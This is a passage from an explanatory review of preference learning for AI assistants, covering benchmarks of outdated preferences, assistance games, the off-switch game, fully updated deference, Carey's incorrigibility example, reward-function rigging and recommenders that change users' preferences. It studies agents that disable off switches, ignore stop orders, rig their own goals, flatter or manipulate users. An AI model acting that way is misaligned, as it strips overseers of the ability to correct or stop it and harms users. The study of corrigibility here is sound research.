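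All 25 models in the main test were less accurate when a preference had changed, by 2.7 percentage points on average. The outdated option, which matched the earlier preference, made up 29.2 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with 25 per cent if they had spread their errors evenly over the four wrong options. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 per cent overall. It chose the outdated option in 31.1 per cent of its errors, or roughly 15 per cent of all its answers to questions where a preference had changed.

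The bias towards old preferences is therefore modest in the main test, where most errors have other causes. It was much larger in some variants. The outdated option accounted for 54.3 per cent of errors when the researchers relaxed the filter that removed easier questions, and 58.8 per cent when users only hinted at their preferences.

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent when it was given only the ten messages that a keyword search ranked highest. A message about a promotion doesn't mention how the user likes to discuss philosophy, so a search for that preference is unlikely to find it.

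Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 questions. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could use the new preference when it was stated, but often failed to infer it.

People can't always infer the new preference either. When three annotators read the earlier preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 87 per cent of 60 cases. The researchers had also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5 per cent of the planned events they studied caused large changes in several related preferences. An assistant that assumed every new job had changed its user's tastes would usually be wrong, so it would often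 do better to ask than to guess.

Memory software can at least flag memories that may need checking. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that when one changes, the software reviews those that depend on it. If a user moves house, for example, the software should recheck what it has stored about their commute. It can keep the old memories as history, since they remain true of the past.

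### When a remembered preference should not apply

Models can also follow a current preference too rigidly. *PairPref* (2026) pairs a situation where a remembered preference should guide the answer with one where something else should override it. Eight models got both situations right in 24 to 66 per cent of pairs when they picked from prepared replies. This fell to 4 to 18 per cent when they wrote their own, mostly because they applied the preference in both situations.

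In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the reply that recommended the urn's coffee. But when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

A user's stated preferences can also conflict with their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the stated preferences in such cases. The paper links this difference to the companies' training methods, though the two models differ in many other ways. A user who switches assistants might therefore get different recommendations from the same history.

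### Keeping a probability model beside the language model

Language models are often better at inferring what someone is like than at using what they infer. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gave seven models up to 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably make them better at predicting the user's rating of another film. A hybrid system leaves the prediction to ordinary software.

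Qiu and colleagues tried this on the flight task. They prompted each language model for the probability of each preference, then used the Bayesian Assistant's rule to choose a flight. This raised the final accuracy of untrained Gemma 2 9B from 37 to 48 per cent and of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 51 to 57, but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 37 to 34. After Bayesian teaching, all three trained models did better without the external rule. The hybrid therefore helps mainly when a model's probability estimates are better than its recommendations.

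Other hybrids divide the work differently. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) describes a program that helps a user find the language model that suits them best. The program keeps an explicit posterior over how much the user values each model, and updates it from comparisons and optional written comments. In *Where and What* (2026), a language model turns a conversation into structured records and estimates which items the user wants. The system stores no separate table of probabilities, which makes it more flexible but harder to check. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses a language model's predictions to choose informative questions about film tastes. With simulated users, this led to better recommendations than letting the model choose its questions unaided.

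An explicit probability model wasn't practical for web shopping, but it would make changes of taste easier to handle for a film service with a known catalogue. Suppose the service estimates a 95 per cent probability that a user prefers the arthouse film to the comedy, and one answer in ten is wrong. If the user picks the comedy once, that probability falls to 68 per cent. Now suppose the user had first mentioned a new baby, and the designers assume a 20 per cent chance that such an event reverses this preference. The language model detects the mention, and the software lowers the probability from 95 to 77 per cent. The same comedy choice then lowers it to 27 per cent, so the user now more likely prefers the comedy.

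## Acting while the preferences are still being learned

The film service has to make recommendations while it is still unsure what the user likes. If it recommends a comedy, it learns whether the user enjoyed that film but nothing about the arthouse film it left out. After a month of comedies, the user may also have come to like them more. A bad film recommendation does little harm, but an agent that spends money or drives a car can do serious damage before its model is accurate. The designers of such an agent therefore also need to know whether it will let someone stop it.

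### Assistance games

The usual formal model of an agent that learns and acts at the same time is the assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, what each of them does, and a parameter θ that describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over θ, and the person knows that prior too.

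The person and the robot share a reward, so the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without the designers having to add either as a separate goal. Someone who wants soup might take out the large pot before the knife, even if the knife is nearer, because a kitchen robot can infer more from the pot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the person's best strategy generally depends on the robot's current beliefs as well as their own goal. If the robot is already filling the pot, the person can start chopping. The response models in earlier sections ignore the agent's beliefs.

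Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used around ten or fewer possible values of θ, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. The paper's environment has about 10^400 possible values, which is closer to the variety of real users' goals.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, and gives efficient algorithms for both. It measures success by assistance regret, which is how far the pair's score falls short of a fraction α of the best joint policy's score. If the best policy would have scored 1,000 points and α is 0.8, a pair that scored 750 has a regret of 50. The guarantee presumably applies to real people only to the extent that they learn as the person's algorithm prescribes.

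### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of control to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value a person knows but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

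Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average. If the robot defers to a person who makes no mistakes, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average is 0.6.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Do nothing | Defer to an error-free person | Defer to a person who is wrong 5% of the time |
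|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to an error-free person is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is because the person's decision provides information about the action's value, which the robot aims to maximize.

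This argument fails if the robot treats a press of the off switch as a random event. If someone pressed the switch half the time regardless of the action, waiting would yield −0.1 in the first row, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Uncertainty therefore makes a robot defer only if it also regards the person's decision as evidence.

The benefit of deferring shrinks as the robot learns. Two favourable answers, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong, raise the probability from 60 to 99 per cent. Deferring to an error-free person is then only 0.02 better than acting. If the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time, acting is better, because the person would block a good action more often than a bad one. With that error rate, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 97.4 per cent sure.

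An order to stop still gives the robot information at that point, but not enough to change its decision. If the robot was 99 per cent sure that the action was good and the person then says "stop", Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 84 per cent, so carrying on still has a positive expected value. If the robot had been only 60 per cent sure, the same order would lower the probability to 7 per cent, and stopping would have the higher expected value.

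Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate why this can be the right result. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, since it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. For a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, they derive the incentive to defer:

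Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief. E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive. It has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or the person is more discerning, and less reason when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

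Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot permanently unsure. In simulations of the game, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to defer but was less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

Later papers relax other assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates their preferences and the robot estimates them with a machine-learning model. The paper proves that the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain about their preferences to leave the switch alone, though uncertainty may not be sufficient. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows the person and the robot to have different information. Even a perfectly rational person can then stop a good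 action if the robot has seen something they haven't, and to the robot this looks much like a mistake.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the action only by letting the person decide, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then choose. The essay *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty to keep it under control.

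Suppose an agent has three equally probable theories of what people want. Satisfying the right one scores 100, and pursuing a wrong one scores 0. If people switch the agent off, they will pursue their own goals less efficiently and score 50. If the agent had to guess now, it would expect to score 33, so it would accept being switched off. But if it could stay on and study people until it was 95 per cent sure before acting, it would expect to score 95. It would then estimate that avoiding the switch is the best plan, even though it is currently just as uncertain as the agent that has to guess.

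This may be good for people if one of the three theories is right, because 95 is better than 50. The danger is that all three are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it is unsure of the colour, it can learn from people's protests. Once it has learned that the colour is red, it has no reason to heed them. The article adds that the AI would have the same reason to resist if its goal differed from people's by only 1 per cent, though the harm might then be much smaller.

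The essay considers several ways to rescue the idea. Designers could make the agent believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people, but then it has less reason to think that people would pursue that goal if they took over. Designers could instead make people's behaviour fit several goals equally well, but then the agent could probably find a plan that served all those goals better than people could. If no observation can show which goal is right, the agent will eventually stop looking for evidence and maximise the average of the remaining goals, which makes it equivalent to an agent with one fixed goal.

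Russell replied to the article, which had explained a criticism by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten published parts of the exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected to the claim that learning human values merely moves the problem up a level. He argued that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but writing an algorithm that finds it is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but replied that a faulty rule would still lead the agent to a wrong goal, which it would then have no reason to let anyone correct. Russell also maintained that the agent would in the end let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

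The disagreement depends largely on how far designers can trust the agent's confidence. In the earlier example, if the robot is right to be 99 per cent sure, overriding a person who is wrong 5 per cent of the time gains 0.03. If the true probability is still 60 per cent, overriding them loses 0.73. Designers should therefore prefer a robot that always defers if they think there is more than a 4 per cent chance that it is this overconfident. The robot can't make this calculation for them, because its 99 per cent figure should already account for all its uncertainty.

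*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that an agent with well-founded uncertainty has a reason to preserve people's ability to correct it, but conjectures that in practice developers will usually get agents with settled goals. It offers no theorem for this and acknowledges rival conjectures.

### Robots with the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can remove a robot's incentive to stop. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A safe action is always worth 1. The robot doesn't know θ but can learn about it from the person's orders. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot uses 2 + 52θ.

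The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so it ignores orders to take the safe one. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which loses 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5, to about −1 even with the best orders. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, whatever it infers from the order.

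The outcome improves if the programmers build in a rule that the robot must stop when told. The person can order the safe action, then order the robot to stop if it takes the risky one instead. This yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. However, if a faulty robot can avoid the situations where the stop order works, it will, and the average is negative again.

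Carey also tries rewarding the robot for stopping. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down and accomplishes nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would have expected from carrying on, its behaviour depends on trivial details. It leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids it if there is something small to gain, such as reusing the switch's parts. Carey concludes that designers should aim for shutdown that depends on one small, verified component rather than on the whole prior and reward function being correct.

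His sign error is an extreme example, and he chose the payoffs to make it disastrous. But his general point is strong, since people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and does what it thinks is best. If the second robot's model is right, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the best possible robot disobeys some orders, so requiring complete obedience leads to worse results.

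The result changes if the robot's model lacks some of the features the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten true features, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still learned to do better than an obedient robot. This is because a robot follows an order only if some set of weights makes that order the best choice, and more orders pass this test when the model has more features. Including too many features is therefore safer when designers are unsure which ones matter.

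Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect that features are missing. It always obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it works out what it would have done if that were the only order it had received. A robot that uses the best-fitting weights should nearly always agree with a single order. If it often disagrees, its features are probably inadequate, so it continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing. Carey warns that a system that allows for only some kinds of error will still resist correction of the others.

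Another approach is to make the agent value keeping its off switch working. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reports that a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility, or openness to correction, in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the agent may have different information. The switch counts as working only if the agent ends up off after it waits for the person and receives the order "off". The agent's cooperation then depends less on its being unsure, but developers would still need a reliable way to give it these utility functions.

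### Steering the answers

An agent that scores itself by the preferences it has learned may benefit from learning preferences that are easy to satisfy. Suppose a film service aims for high ratings and has many good comedies, so it expects an average rating of 9 from users classed as comedy fans and 6 from those classed as arthouse fans. It classes each user by asking them once to choose between the two genres. One user picks comedy 80 per cent of the time on Fridays and 30 per cent on Sundays. Asking on a Friday gives an expected rating of 8.4, against 6.9 on a Sunday, so the service would ask on Friday even if the Sunday answer were a better guide to the user's tastes.

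Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that help to prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. This is the martingale property from the tests of language models, applied to every way the agent might act. The stronger property is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the agent only discovers facts about the world that its actions don't affect. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

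P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, μ is a possible world and h is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent's history can then change its beliefs about which world it is in, but not which reward function is right in that world.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if told "banker" but only 1 if told "doctor". The properties of this learning rule depend on what the parents might say.

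| What the child believes | Can the child rig the result? | Can the child influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If their answers are independent, the child has a 50 per cent chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the choice of parent makes no difference on average. But in a world where the parents disagree, the child determines the career by choosing whom to ask.

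Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a limited sense. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same reward function on average after every history. The constructed process can be strange. For the child with independent parents, when both would answer "banker", the right goal under the constructed process is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

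An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal from winning to losing. Either way, each colour has a 50 per cent chance of being the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still changes its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

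A riggable learning process can make an agent act wastefully. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the agent 1 point under either goal. The agent still accepts that loss to be given the easier goal, because it then scores 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid, where each move subtracted 0.1 points, and treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. An agent that already knew she would say "banker" still walked over to ask her, because its goal changed only when it heard the answer. It scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the banker's money. It expected 4.9 points because its own goal still gave the two careers equal weight, but it scored −0.1 on the correct goal. When the parents' answers were independent,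 the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but scored 2.45 on the correct goal, while an agent that followed the mother's answer scored 5.0.

The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default behaviour. An agent told to maximise whatever goal is written in an envelope an hour from now can write that goal itself. If the goal is instead what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own. For the film service, this could mean estimating what a user would have answered on a randomly chosen day, regardless of when the service actually asked.

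The remedy requires designers to specify the default and define what counts as a genuine answer. It also conflicts with correcting the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. A fixed rule protects against manipulation by the agent, but it also preserves any mistakes the designers made.

### Changing the person

An uninfluenceable process relies on there being a settled fact about what the person wants, but an agent can change the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues model this with a reward function that can change at every step, partly in response to the agent's actions.

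In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the recommender adds up Bob's ratings as they come in, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The recommender therefore scores higher by changing Bob, even though he objects at the start. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

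Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either lets the agent influence the person in ways the person might not want or stops the agent from doing much good.

| Objective | Which preferences judge the agent | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | The agent gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | The agent can ignore every earlier objection |
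| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | The agent may prevent a change of mind, or change the person anyway to reach an early goal |
| Natural shifts | The preferences the person would have had without the agent | The agent can't help them develop further, and may still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the agent must not alter how they develop | Often the agent can do little or nothing |
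| Myopic reward | The person's preferences at the next step only | The agent can still use clickbait, and it can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still lead the person away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All the preferences the person could come to have | One objection is enough to rule out an action |

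Measuring a chatbot by people's judgements of its finished responses is closest to measuring final reward. A response can still win approval by flattering its reader, as in the GPT-4o update, or by hiding information.

Judging by a person's initial preferences can also give the agent a reason to change the person, as with the would-be poet, even though it looks safer. Regularly retraining the reward model may not help, because if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, he may ask for more of the same every time the developers consult him.

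Shortening the period over which the agent adds up its reward is also an unreliable solution. A short period gives the agent less time to change someone and benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of problems, maximising real-time reward over a long enough period always favours changing the person if the average reward after the change can be higher. But some harmful influence pays off immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, and only an agent that considers the later loss has a reason to avoid it.

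The mathematics can't determine which changes are acceptable. The researchers show that the same numbers that describe Bob's conspiracy theories can also describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is useful largely because it changes people. The researchers' examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in a real product. The researchers also assume that the agent knows how a person's preferences would change, whereas a real agent would have to learn this too.

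Developers can at least measure an agent's influence on preferences, which Carroll and colleagues define as the difference between how preferences develop with the agent and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. A film service could approximate this by giving a random group of users an unpersonalised list. If 40 per cent of the other users come to prefer comedies within six months, compared with 25 per cent of this group, personalisation accounts for about 15 percentage points. To find out whether users welcome the change, the service would have to ask them before it happens as well as after, because users who have come to love comedies are likely to approve of it.
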